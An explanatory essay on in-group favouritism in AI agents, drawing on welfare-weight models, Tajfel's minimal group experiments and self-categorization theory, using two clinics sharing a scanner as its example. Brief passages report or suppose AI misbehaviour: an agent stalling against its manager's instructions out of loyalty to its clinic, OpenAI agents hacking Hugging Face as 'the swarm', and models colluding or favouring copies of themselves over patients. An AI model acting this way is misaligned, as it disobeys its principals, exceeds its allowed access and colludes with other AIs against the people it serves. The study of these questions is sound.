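# When an AI identifies with a group: in-group favouritism and the treatment of outsiders

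## What does it mean for an AI to identify with a group?

In-group favouritism is the habit of giving members of one's own group more than outsiders in the same position, only because they are members. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century, and in the past few years researchers have begun to look for it in AI agents. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions over several steps rather than only answering questions. Companies increasingly deploy agents as members of a group, such as a team of other agents, a firm's staff, or one party's side in a negotiation. The question is whether training or prompting an agent to be helpful as a member of a group leads it to give less weight to outsiders, and who those outsiders are.

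### A scanner that two clinics share

Suppose two clinics share a medical scanner, and clinic A runs an agent that books it. One slot is free tomorrow. On an agreed scale of medical benefit, the slot is worth 4 to a patient of clinic A and 6 to a patient of clinic B.

Clinic A is the agent's *principal*, a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. If the agent counts clinic A as its own group, then clinic A, with its staff and patients, is the *in-group*, and clinic B is an *out-group*. The B patient is an *outsider*, meaning anyone the agent's action affects who is not in the group the agent serves or identifies with. An emergency patient who belongs to neither clinic is also an outsider, and is easy to overlook because there is no rival group to complain on that patient's behalf.

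Who gets the slot depends on how much each patient counts. A *welfare weight* is the number by which an agent in effect multiplies another party's gain or loss when it chooses. The agent then picks the option with the highest total:

value of an option = (weight on A × benefit to A) + (weight on B × benefit to B)

If the weight on A is 1, booking the A patient is worth 4 and booking the B patient is worth 6 times the weight on B. The agent therefore books the A patient whenever the weight on B is below two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the two bookings are worth the same. An agent that weights both patients equally books the B patient.

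| Weight on B | Slot worth 4 to A and 6 to B | Slot that no A patient can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (impartial) | B gets it (6 against 4) | B gets it |
| 0.8 (mild favouritism) | B gets it (4.8 against 4) | B gets it |
| 0.5 (stronger favouritism) | A gets it (3 against 4) | B gets it |
| 0 (indifference) | A gets it (0 against 4) | No preference between B and an empty slot |
| −0.1 (hostility) | A gets it (−0.6 against 4) | It stays empty |

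Favouritism here means giving outsiders any lower weight than the in-group. Indifference is a weight of zero, and hostility is a negative weight. An indifferent agent will do nothing to help clinic B's patients, while a hostile one will accept a loss to its own patients to keep them out. At a weight of −0.1, for example, it would sacrifice up to 0.6 of benefit to its own patients to stop a B patient from using a slot worth 6. Helping one's own group at a personal sacrifice, combined with indifference or hostility to others, is called *parochial altruism*. The agent's *circle of concern* includes everyone to whom it gives a positive weight, so B patients with a weight of 0.5 are still inside it, though they count for less than the agent's own patients.

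A single booking reveals very little about the weight an agent gives to outsiders. Weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.1 all send the contested slot to clinic A, and a weight of 0.8 changes the outcome only when the two benefits are closer together. A lower weight means that the agent puts its own side first, but not necessarily that it is wrong to do so. Clinic A may, for example, have paid for that morning's slots.

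Economists have used this formula in experiments on people. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) sorted volunteers into two groups by their taste in paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, let them work on a problem by online chat, and then had them play short two-person games for money. These groups were close to what psychologists call minimal groups, which have an arbitrary basis and no shared history or interests. In Chen and Li's model, the weights on a player's own payoff and the partner's payoff add up to 1. When the player was ahead, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was 0.474 if the partner was from the same group and 0.323 if the partner was from the other. Rescaled so that the player's own weight is 1, as in the scanner example, the partner's weights become about 0.90 and 0.48.

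When the player was behind, the weight on an out-group partner was −0.112, meaning the player would give up about ten cents to take a dollar from that partner. The weight on an in-group partner was indistinguishable from zero. Some of this spite is unrelated to groups, since players in sessions without groups also put a slightly negative weight, −0.049, on a partner who was ahead of them. The same people showed favouritism in one position and mild hostility in another, so a welfare weight should be read as a summary of how someone chooses in a given kind of situation rather than as a fixed trait.

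Researchers now fit similar functions to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an altruism parameter, the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff. The parameter runs from 0 to 1, so it can represent indifference to the partner but not hostility. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fits a function of an agent's own payoff and its opponent's, and also uses that function in fine-tuning, so a developer might train a model towards particular payoff weights as well as measure them.

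The weighted sum can't represent rules such as taking turns or giving each clinic half the slots. An agent that books the A patient because it was A's turn has shown no favouritism. The sum may still be a reasonable first approximation of how current models allocate. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) put 20 language models in charge of scarce resources and found that many leaned strongly towards efficiency at the expense of fairness.

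### Serving a group, being rewarded for it, identifying with it

The agent may book the A patient because clinic A's manager told it to fill A's list first, because its score goes up with every A patient scanned, or because it treats clinic A's interests as its own. These reasons look the same from the outside, and people often confuse them. The computer scientists Perrault and Wilder (2026) make this complaint in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* about commentary on recent incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated with one another during training runs. Some instances seemed to sacrifice their own chances at a task to help the rest. They may have valued the others' success for itself, or helping may have served some further goal.

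The simplest case is an AI that serves a group. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes those whose instructions a model should follow from those whose interests it should give weight to. A Claude agent that negotiates for one person should be honest and considerate toward the other party, but should not represent their interests. On this view, the scheduling agent does not take instructions from Clinic B, but it should still give weight to the interests of Clinic B's patients.

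OpenAI distinguishes more sharply between serving an organisation and sharing its aims. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the company's rules and the instructions of developers and users. Both documents describe targets, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet its own.

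An agent that works for a score has no stake in clinic A as such. Score it on B patients and it will book B patients. (What a reward during *training* leaves behind is harder to say. It might be obedience, a taste for high scores or a real attachment to the group.)

*Identification* means treating membership of a group as part of what one is, so that the group's interests guide action as one's own would. It can be seen when instructions and scores don't cover a situation, or when they conflict with the group's interests. Suppose that the manager of clinic A, who is about to take a job at clinic B, tells the agent to hand over a month of A's slots to B. An agent that merely serves the manager would comply, but one that identifies with clinic A would have a reason to stall. Identification can therefore work against obedience and is not a stronger form of it.

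Perrault and Wilder offer a similar test using reward. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern for their group should keep helping when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, whereas one that helps only because they happen to share goals should stop.

*Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) draws a similar distinction between identification and commitment in human organisations. A committed employee has a positive attitude to the firm but remains separate from it, and could transfer that attitude to another employer. An employee who identifies with the firm perceives a oneness with that particular firm, and is therefore hurt by its failures.

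Identification is more than a very high welfare weight, as a small game shows. Clinic A runs two agents, one that books the scanner and one that books the technicians, and they cannot communicate. If both choose the morning, each scores 2. If both choose the afternoon, each scores 1. If they choose differently, each scores 0. Both should obviously choose the morning, but under standard game theory each agent has reason to do so only if it expects the other to, and the theory gives it no reason to expect that. Raising the weight that each puts on the other's payoff does not help, because their payoffs are already identical.

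In *Team Reasoning*, the philosopher Gold sets out one solution to this puzzle, which game theorists call Hi-Lo. A player who identifies with the group replaces the question "what do I want, and what should I do to get it?" with "what do we want, and what should I do to play my part?", and the answer to the second question is the morning. Hindriks (2012) describes group identification in this tradition as a change in whose payoffs count and a change in who is acting. The welfare weight captures only the change in payoffs, as does any experiment that just asks an agent to divide points between two parties.

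The theory's founders disagreed about what identification requires. Gold explains that, for Michael Bacharach, someone who identifies with a group adopts its goals and does what is best for it even if some members do not reciprocate. For Robert Sugden, such a person is ready to do their part but need not pursue the group's aim alone. The definition above is closer to Bacharach's. On Sugden's view, an agent that stops cooperating with its colleagues once they stop cooperating with it may have identified with them all along.

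When applied to an AI, "identify" describes behaviour and implies nothing about experience. By contrast, Ashforth and colleagues put thought and feeling at the core of identification in people ("I am A", it matters to me, I feel something about it). They treat behaviour as a likely result, which pressure from a boss or a competing loyalty can block. Behaviour is what researchers can observe most directly in an AI system. Cassel (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, also focuses on behaviour when studying how models treat one another. One check is whether a model that designs experiments on other models gives them a way to leave an interaction. Cassel regards it as uncertain whether models have welfare interests at all.

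What an agent says about its group is a weaker guide than how it behaves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, moved agents from one group to another and then asked which they belonged to. Three OpenAI models still preferred the old group 79 to 89 per cent of the time, but they handed out points according to their new label.

### How an agent comes to have a group

The simplest way to give an agent a group is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from the company that deploys it, such as "You are the scheduling assistant of clinic A." A fuller role or persona does the same in more detail. The effects may go beyond how the agent allocates resources. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), which studies agents with personas, warns that in-group favouritism may lead them to discount useful information from out-group peers. A scheduling agent with that bias could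 give equal weight to both clinics' patients and still disadvantage clinic B by doubting its reports of how urgent its patients are.

Membership can also come from *post-training*, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant or agent with a set character and aims. The model keeps a membership learned this way wherever it is used, whatever the prompt.

A history of working together may also lead an agent to favour its group. Chen placed agents in two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. In later decisions where agents lost every point they gave away, the group label alone produced a bias of only about 2 points out of 10 towards the in-group. The history added roughly another 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models. Chen does not take this as a sign of identity. The favouritism nearly vanished when agents saw a scripted history in which everyone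 split points evenly, and it reversed when they saw their own group favour the other. The agents seem to have been copying their group's behaviour rather than showing loyalty to it. A scheduling agent loyal to clinic A would keep favouring it even after seeing its staff give their slots away.

These routes probably differ in how long their effects last. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish situated identification, which is triggered by cues in the setting and fades when they go, from deep identification, which changes how people see themselves across settings. Situated identification depends on *salience*, the degree to which a membership is active and shapes judgment in a given situation. A line in a prompt looks like a cue of this kind. Post-training might produce something closer to deep identification, though the evidence so far suggests that it has produced little.

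Perrault and Wilder ran models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to pay for its own running, and asked them to choose between packages of credits for themselves and for another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as highly as its own, a welfare weight of 1, whether the prompt called that model its "continuation" or its "fork". In otherwise identical wording, both prompts described the other model as a duplicate with the whole conversation so far. But Sol was usually willing to be shut down to give a "continuation" 10,000 extra credits, and almost never willing to do so for a "fork", so changing one word changed what it treated as itself. Perrault and Wilder conclude that today's models' dispositions on this are not very firm, and they expect developers to build in firmer ones as agents take on longer and more independent work.

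An agent can also identify with more than one group at a time. Clinic B may well have its own scheduling agent, and that agent may be another copy of the same model. The agent at clinic A could then identify with both its clinic and the other copies of its model. When the two agents bargain over tomorrow's slot, the booking clinic A's agent prefers can depend on whether it is more loyal to its clinic or to the other copy.

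## How little does it take for people to favour their own group?

The staff of a clinic share an employer, a budget and a list of patients, so it is no surprise when they put their own patients first. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to discover how much people need to share before they favour their own group. One leading theory traced hostility between groups to competition for scarce things such as wealth, power or prestige. Tajfel planned to start with groups that had no conflict, history or contact, then gradually make them more meaningful until favouritism appeared, but people favoured their own group before he had added anything.

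### Dots, paintings and payments to strangers

Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* summarises the first experiment, which involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol. The boys estimated how many dots flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy in private that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator" or, in some cases, that he was "accurate" or "inaccurate", but they assigned these labels at random. The boys already knew one another, but none knew who else was in his group.

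Each boy then worked through a booklet of *payoff matrices*. A payoff matrix is two rows of numbers in which each column gives a pair of payments, one to each of two other boys. The boy had to pick one column, knowing only the code number and group of each recipient. The numbers stood for tenths of a penny. He could never pay himself, so he did not earn more by favouring his own group.

Brown (2011), in *Social Categorization and Prejudice*, reprints one matrix that Tajfel and colleagues used in 1971. Its options for dividing points run from 18 for a member of one group and 5 for a member of the other, through 17 and 6, to 5 and 18. More than seven in ten participants favoured their own group. The average choice gave the in-group member 13 or 14 points and the out-group member 9 or 10. When both recipients came from the same group, whether their own or the other, the boys in the first experiment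 divided the points fairly.

Fairness also restrained the boys who favoured their own side. Every column in this matrix adds up to 23, so each step moves one point from one recipient to the other. Someone who maximised the weighted sum from the scanner example, with any weight below 1 on the out-group, would give 18 points to the in-group member and 5 to the out-group member. The average participant went only about a third of the way from an even split to that choice.

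### Reading one matrix

In the second experiment the boys judged twelve paintings, and the experimenters told them they belonged to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group". The experimenters had again assigned the groups at random. The new matrices had thirteen columns and could show which goal a boy was pursuing. He might want an equal split (*fairness*), the largest total for the two recipients (*maximum joint profit*), the most for his own group's member (*maximum in-group profit*), or the largest lead over the other group (*maximum difference*).

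These are some of the columns that a member of the Kandinsky group could choose from when paying one boy from each group:

| Column | Klee boy (out-group) | Kandinsky boy (in-group) | Total | In-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 19 | 44 | −6 |
| 4 | 19 | 16 | 35 | −3 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 12 | 23 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 17 | +3 |
| 13 | 1 | 7 | 8 | +6 |

A boy who wants the largest total picks column 1, and so does one who cares only about how much the Kandinsky boy gets. A fair-minded boy picks column 7. Column 13 appeals only to someone who wants the Kandinsky boy to win by as much as possible, since it gives the in-group 12 fewer points than column 1 and the out-group 24 fewer.

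Joint profit and in-group profit both peak in column 1 of this matrix, so distinguishing them requires a different one. A matrix that ran from 19 for the in-group and 1 for the out-group to 7 and 25 would work, because the first column would be best for the in-group while the last would have the larger total (32 against 20).

The experimenters also showed each matrix with the two groups swapped. In that version, the Kandinsky boy gets 25 in column 1 and the Klee boy gets 19, so the total, the in-group's payment and the in-group's lead are all largest in that column. Comparing a person's choices in the two versions shows how much the lead matters to them. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, describes a hypothetical participant who gives 21 to the in-group and 17 to the out-group in the swapped version, two columns from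 the largest total. In the version shown above, the same person gives 10 and 7, nine columns from the largest total. The seven-column difference is the "pull" of maximum difference, which can be as high as 12. Someone who chose 13 and 13 both times would score zero.

Brown reports that the Kandinsky group's average choice on the matrix in the table lay between columns 7 and 8, so the in-group boy received 6 or 7 points less than he could have. Psychologists usually describe this as a preference for beating the other group over getting more points for one's own, but a milder reading is also possible. Giving up the first 6 points only brings the two boys level, and the in-group boy gets ahead only if more are given up. A boy who disliked seeing his own side fall behind, but had no wish to win, would have chosen 13 points for each.

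The weighted sum also fits this matrix poorly. Each step to the right takes 1 point from the in-group and 2 from the out-group, so it raises the sum only if the weight on the out-group is below −0.5. The weighted sum therefore predicts column 1 for any weight above −0.5 and column 13 for any weight below it. An average near the middle must come from a preference for equality, or from combining the choices of people with different preferences.

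Blank's data suggest that both are true. He classified 32 participants in a standard minimal group experiment by the aim that best explained their choices on a matrix of this kind, counting ties as fractions. Fairness was the main aim for 15.5 of them. Seven mainly tried to maximise their own group's lead, and two the other group's lead. One mainly tried to get the largest total, and 6.5 the smallest. The average pull of maximum difference was only 0.67, which could easily be due to chance. So an average can make everyone look slightly biased when many people are choosing fairly and a smaller number are trying to put their own group ahead. The sample is small, though, and this measure can classify people who choose columns at random as fair.

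Dislike of falling behind can't fully explain this favouritism. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) report that participants in several experiments chose columns closer to the maximum total for two in-group members than for two out-group members, even though giving the out-group pair more would have taken nothing from the in-group. A more extreme version in the scanner example would be leaving a slot empty because only clinic B's patients could use it.

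### Did the participants guess what was wanted?

In his 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, Tajfel concluded that merely dividing people into groups was apparently enough to trigger discrimination. An obvious objection is that boys in the same group thought they had something in common. A boy who believes he shares a taste for Klee with number 74 may favour number 74 for that reason, as he might favour a fellow football fan.

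Billig and Tajfel removed this possibility in 1973 by openly assigning people to groups at random. Tajfel and Turner report that the results were the same. People in random groups even discriminated more than people who were told they were alike but were not put in groups.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that participants may conclude they are supposed to discriminate, because the experimenter sorts them into groups, prints the groups on every page and offers a way to treat them differently. Gerard and Hoyt raised this worry in 1974, and Tajfel and Turner answered it in two ways. First, participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the "appropriate" way to behave. Only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and they did not always act in line with it. Second, a hint that groups matter could just as well have prompted participants to share fairly,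 or to cooperate in getting as much money as possible out of the experimenters. Even if participants were responding to a hint, we would still need to explain why it so reliably led them to compete.

Under the second answer, the behaviour may still be a response to a cue about what is expected, and the question is where that expectation comes from. Later work suggests that such cues matter. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed minimal group experiments since 1970 and found some of the strongest evidence for the effect of priming norms, or bringing a standard of conduct to mind before the task. According to Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, reminders of loyalty or competition increased discrimination in these studies and reminders of equality reduced it.

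Chen and Li, whose two-person games supplied the welfare weights for people in the scanner example, tested the guessing problem more directly. In most of their sessions each person decided what to do with an in-group partner and with an out-group partner, which makes the comparison hard to miss. In other sessions each person met partners of only one kind. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the two designs in any game. That counts against the idea that people discriminate because the experimenter has put the two groups side by side, although participants still knew that there were groups. (The worry is sharper for language models, which may have read about Tajfel's experiments in training.)

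The effect extends beyond British schoolboys. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 20-country study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) that found favouritism in minimal groups in every country, though to varying degrees. An earlier comparison found more favouritism in the United States than in Japan. Most of the older evidence comes from white, middle-class university students, so the typical size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

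### When favouritism costs the giver something

Tajfel's participants were handing out the experimenters' money, not their own. An agent or a person who serves a group often has to give something up for it, and the evidence that minimal groups produce favouritism is weaker when favouritism requires a sacrifice.

Chen and Li analysed data from 562 participants, most of them students at the University of Michigan. In a task like Tajfel's, but with real payments, participants first divided tokens between a member of their own group and a member of the other. They gave the member of their own group more, by 32 to 38 per cent of the total. Participants then played games that affected their own earnings, in which the second player chose between two outcomes.

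Chen and Li estimated the welfare weights by finding the ones that best fitted people's choices. They assumed that a player is more likely to choose an outcome the more its weighted value exceeds that of the other outcome. Control participants played the same games without being divided into groups.

In the control sessions, players who were ahead put a weight of about 0.75 on their partner's payoff, relative to a weight of 1 on their own. The weight was 0.90 for in-group partners and 0.48 for out-group partners, so dividing people into groups reduced the weight on outsiders' payoffs more than it increased the weight on insiders' payoffs.

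Earnings followed the same pattern. Pairs from different groups had lower expected earnings than pairs in the control sessions, while the gain for pairs from the same group was too small to distinguish from chance. Players were also about 19 percentage points more likely to reward an in-group partner for a helpful move, and about 13 points less likely to punish one for a harmful move.

Chen and Li's main treatment was not minimal, since group members chatted online before the games, so they removed its parts one at a time. Sorting people by having them draw a coloured slip from a stack of envelopes worked as well as sorting them by their taste in paintings. The chat raised people's reported attachment to their group by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, but it significantly changed behaviour in only one of 24 games. Without the chat and the token-sharing task, 56 per cent of participants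 treated in-group and out-group partners differently, compared with 39 per cent in the full version. Chen and Li suspect that the effect of being put in a group fades with time, which would explain the higher figure, since the games in the shorter version came straight after the sorting.

Other economists have found less favouritism. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2007) put people in near-minimal groups and had them play two standard games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperated as often with the out-group as with the in-group unless the experimenters made the groups more salient. Eckel and Grossman (2005) studied contributions to a common pot and concluded that a team label alone was not enough to overcome self-interest, although solving problems as a team did raise cooperation.

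Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments on cooperation that used both laboratory groups and natural ones such as nationalities. They found that people cooperate more with their own group. The effect was small to medium, which by convention means a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. If cooperation is normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with an in-group partner would cooperate more than a randomly chosen person with an out-group partner about 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism. A partner's group is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how any one person will treat that partner.

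### Pride in the group, or hope of a return

Tajfel and Turner explained the results with *social identity theory*. Part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to, and people want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others. In a minimal group experiment, the groups can be compared only on points, so the only way to make the "Klee group" worth belonging to is to give it more points than the other group. The theory therefore explains why people accept fewer points for their own group in exchange for a lead over the other. It predicts this favouritism only when people see the membership as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison, and the other group is a relevant one to compare with.

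The rival explanation is that people favour their group because they expect it to favour them. No boy in Tajfel's experiments could pay himself, but each took home what the other boys gave him. If he assumed that members of his group would look after each other, giving to them may have felt like doing his part in an exchange. In fact it could not earn him more, because the choices were anonymous and his own had no effect on anyone else's. So the explanation only works if people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where group members do tend to return favours.

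Jaap Rabbie came to this view through an experiment he ran with Murray Horwitz before Tajfel's. Brown describes how they divided Dutch schoolchildren who did not know each other into "green" and "blue" groups. In some sessions a coin toss decided which group would win transistor radios, and the children then rated members of their own group more favourably. The labels alone seemed to have no effect. Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that people need to depend on one another before they favour their group. They later tested more children with labels alone and did find some bias, but the effect was weaker and took the larger sample to detect.

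In an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari (2000), summarised by Chen and Li, participants played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with many levels of cooperation. When both players moved at the same time, people cooperated more with their own group. The difference disappeared when participants believed that they were moving first and that their partner would respond. A first mover can hope that the partner will return a kindness directly, whatever group the partner is in. Yamagishi and Kiyonari argue that people rely on the group label only when they have no such prospect and must depend on a general expectation that insiders help insiders.

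The pooled evidence supports this. Balliet and colleagues found stronger favouritism when players moved simultaneously than when they moved in turn. They also found that it was stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. This second result fits poorly with social identity theory. If I know we are in the same group but you don't, I can still take pride in our group by helping you, but I can't expect you to treat me as a fellow member.

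People who identify more strongly with their group also tend to favour it more. Social identity theory predicts this, because a label should not matter to people who have not made it part of their self-image. But experimenters can't assign strong identification at random, as they can labels, and people who feel close to a group may also expect more from it, which could explain the favouritism. *Predicting intergroup fairness and ingroup bias in the minimal group paradigm* compared social identity theory with a theory that people favour their group only when each side has power over the other's rewards. Social identity theory predicted how participants rated the two groups better than it predicted how they shared out resources.

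Chen and Li's games are stronger evidence that people favour their own group even when they can't expect direct repayment. The estimates come from the choices of the second player, who moves after the partner has finished. Players were paired at random and learned no results until the end, so the second player could not expect anything in return from that partner. Second players still put more weight on the payoff of an in-group partner than on that of an out-group one. A general habit of helping insiders might explain this, since the same people met other members of their group in other games.

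For the scheduling agent, the two explanations resemble the difference between identifying with clinic A and being rewarded for serving it. If the agent favours clinic A because it expects something in return, it should do so less when clinic A's patients have nothing to offer, and it should treat clinic B almost as well if clinic B reliably returns favours. If it favours clinic A because it identifies with it, neither change should make much difference. The two explanations are harder to separate on Robert Sugden's account of team reasoning, in which identifying with a group means being ready to do one's part as long as the others do theirs. A person who helps insiders, expecting them to do the same, may be identifying with the group in this sense.

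## What decides where "we" ends?

The experimenter told Tajfel's boys which group they belonged to, but outside the laboratory people belong to many groups at once. A nurse at clinic A may see a nurse from clinic B as a rival when the clinics argue over the scanner, and as one of her own when the government proposes to freeze nurses' pay. Social identity theory explains why people want their group to do well. In 1987, Tajfel's former student John Turner and several colleagues published *self-categorization theory* to explain which group people have in mind at a given moment.

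### From "I" to "we"

Hornsey (2008) explains in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* that Turner and colleagues thought people can see themselves at three main levels. The nurse can think of herself as a particular person, as a member of a group that differs from other groups, or as a human being. Groups at the middle level can contain smaller groups, such as a ward within a clinic. They also proposed a *functional antagonism* between levels, meaning that as one becomes more salient, the others become less so.

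When the group level is salient, people see themselves and other members less as individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the group's *prototype*, their picture of a typical member. Psychologists call this *depersonalization*. Clinicians use the same word for an unrelated feeling of detachment from oneself. People still have a sense of self, but they define it by the group. The prototype also guides their behaviour, because it includes what members ought to think, feel and do.

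This idea changed how some psychologists explain crowds. An older theory held that anonymity weakens people's self-awareness, and with it their restraint. Reicher, Spears and Postmes argued in 1995 that anonymity instead shifts people from a personal identity to a group one, so that they follow the group's norms more closely, whether those norms are violent or kind.

Depersonalization also makes it hard to tell loyalty to a group from copying what it does. Chen's agents nearly stopped favouring their own group after seeing everyone split points evenly, which looked like copying. But a person who identified strongly with a fair-minded group might do the same because they had adopted its norms. Showing an agent only the other group's behaviour could help separate the two explanations. An agent that simply copies should imitate that behaviour too, whereas self-categorization theory predicts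 that people follow their own group's norms and may move away from the other group's.

### Readiness and fit

Turner's colleague Penelope Oakes and others argued that accessibility and fit together make a category salient. *Accessibility* is how ready a person is to use the category. It can be brief, because something has just brought the category to mind, or lasting, because the person often uses it or has a motive to.

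*Fit* is how well the category matches the situation. "Clinic A" fits a meeting well if its staff agree with one another more than with anyone else, which psychologists call comparative fit. It fits even better if there is also normative fit, meaning that people disagree in the way others expect, with each clinic's staff arguing for their own patients.

Comparative fit has a simple measure:

meta-contrast ratio = average difference between members and non-members ÷ average difference among members

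Suppose each clinic sends two people to a meeting about how much scanner time to reserve for emergency patients. Clinic A's people want 0 and 10 per cent, and clinic B's want 20 and 30. Clinic A's people differ from each other by 10 points and from clinic B's by an average of 20, so clinic A's ratio is 20 divided by 10, or 2. Clinic B's ratio is also 2. A "moderates" category of the people who want 10 and 20 per cent has a ratio of 1.5. A category containing all four people has no ratio, because there is nobody outside it to compare them with.

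Then the director of the city hospital arrives and demands 100 per cent.

| Possible "we" | Average difference from everyone else | Average difference within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Clinic B | 38.3 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Both clinics | 85 | 16.7 | 5.1 |

The category that fits best now includes both clinics, though nobody from either has changed their mind. Salzarulo (2006) gives an everyday example in *A Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model Based on the Principle of Meta-Contrast*. Two French speakers who pass each other in Paris feel little in common, but they would feel very close if they met in a small village in the Amazon. Context can also change how people see an out-group. Hornsey cites an experiment in which Australians' stereotype of Americans changed when Iraq was added as a second country for comparison.

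The ratio is not a complete rule. If the hospital director brings a colleague who also wants 100 per cent, the ratio for clinic A rises to 5.75 while the ratio for both clinics stays at 5.1. A larger opposing delegation would then split the clinics again, which is probably not what the theory was meant to predict. The average gives each person equal weight, so the hospital staff, whose positions are further from clinic A's, outweigh the staff of clinic B.

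Salzarulo's model subtracts one kind of difference from the other instead of dividing, and adds a setting for how widely opinions usually vary within a group. He fitted the model's settings to data from an experiment on people. With those settings, two simulated agents with opinions of 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 move towards each other. If they start at 0.3 and 0.7, each treats the other as an out-group and they move further apart. The group's prototype depends partly on what sets the group apart from outsiders, so a group can end up with a more extreme view than any of its members started with.

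### The boundaries open to an AI

For a person, the lowest level is rarely in doubt, because "I" refers to one body with one life. Perrault and Wilder point out that AI agents have no such clear place to locate the self. A developer can copy an agent, branch it or retrain it, and the agent may have no single future of its own.

Philosophers who ask which part of an AI system might count as an individual have several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss five:

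- **The model**, defined by its architecture and its *weights*, the numbers that training sets.
- **A physical instance**, or the hardware that runs the model. A single chip may handle many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between data centres.
- **A virtual instance**, or the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the hardware is.
- **A thread**, which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through the conversation.
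- **A persona**, or a stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest candidates are the virtual instance and two views based on personas, but they allow that there may be no single right answer. They also mention the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's suggestion that what "I" refers to may vary with context.

*The Artificial Self*, by Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2026), is about the identities a model could adopt. According to Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026), the identities it lists include the instance, the weights, the persona, the model's lineage, a collective, and the model together with the software built around it. Douglas and colleagues used system prompts to give models different boundaries, and they argue that changing the boundary can alter behaviour as much as changing the model's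 goals.

An AI's "we" could also end at the group it works with or for. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face referred to themselves as "the swarm" or "the collective". The paper also mentions strong pressure to conform to the group's norms.

Suppose clinic A's scheduling agent is negotiating with clinic B's, which is another copy of the same model. Where A's agent draws the boundary of "we" matters for both clinics. The table shows who falls inside each boundary it might draw. A *continuation* is the same conversation carried forward, and a *fork* is a duplicate that shares the history so far and then runs separately.

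| What the agent counts as "we" | Clinic A's patients | Clinic B's agent | Clinic B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation, its continuation or its forks | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| All copies of the same weights | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The model family, including older and newer versions | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The agents working on clinic A's task | Outside | Outside | Outside |
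| The developer and its models | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The user's side, here clinic A | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| All AIs | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Humans and AIs together | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The patients the agent works for are part of its "we" only if the boundary is drawn around the user's side or around humans and AIs together. An agent could widen its "we" from one conversation to every AI without including any patients. It may still give patients outside the boundary a positive welfare weight, but for reasons other than membership.

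Some of these boundaries also erase the difference between the individual and the group. A nurse who helps another nurse is still helping someone else, whereas a model that takes itself to be all copies of its weights would see helping a copy as helping itself. An observer could not easily tell that model's favouritism from self-interest.

### Moving the boundary

If self-categorization theory applies to agents, the boundary of "we" should shift with the prompt and the situation. A system prompt would make a category accessible for a short time, and post-training could make the effect last. The other parties present would affect which category fits, so agents from two rival companies might come to see themselves as "we AIs" when a human joins the negotiation.

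Researchers once expected that they would have to program such shifts by hand. Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada (2020), in *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents*, proposed a design in which an agent interprets its social surroundings and then selects the knowledge and behaviour that suit them. A sentence of text can produce some of the same effects in language models.

Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. One sentence in the system prompt assigned the model to a group, and each peer's answer carried a group label. The labels were arbitrary colours, "AI" and "human", or the names of model families. Without labels, the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 per cent of the time. On average, the rate rose to 16.7 per cent when the peers were from the model's own group and fell to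 7.6 per cent when they were from the other group. The effect is smaller than in people. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, the corresponding rate was 32 per cent, rising to 58 per cent with peers from the person's own group and falling to 8 per cent with peers from the other group.

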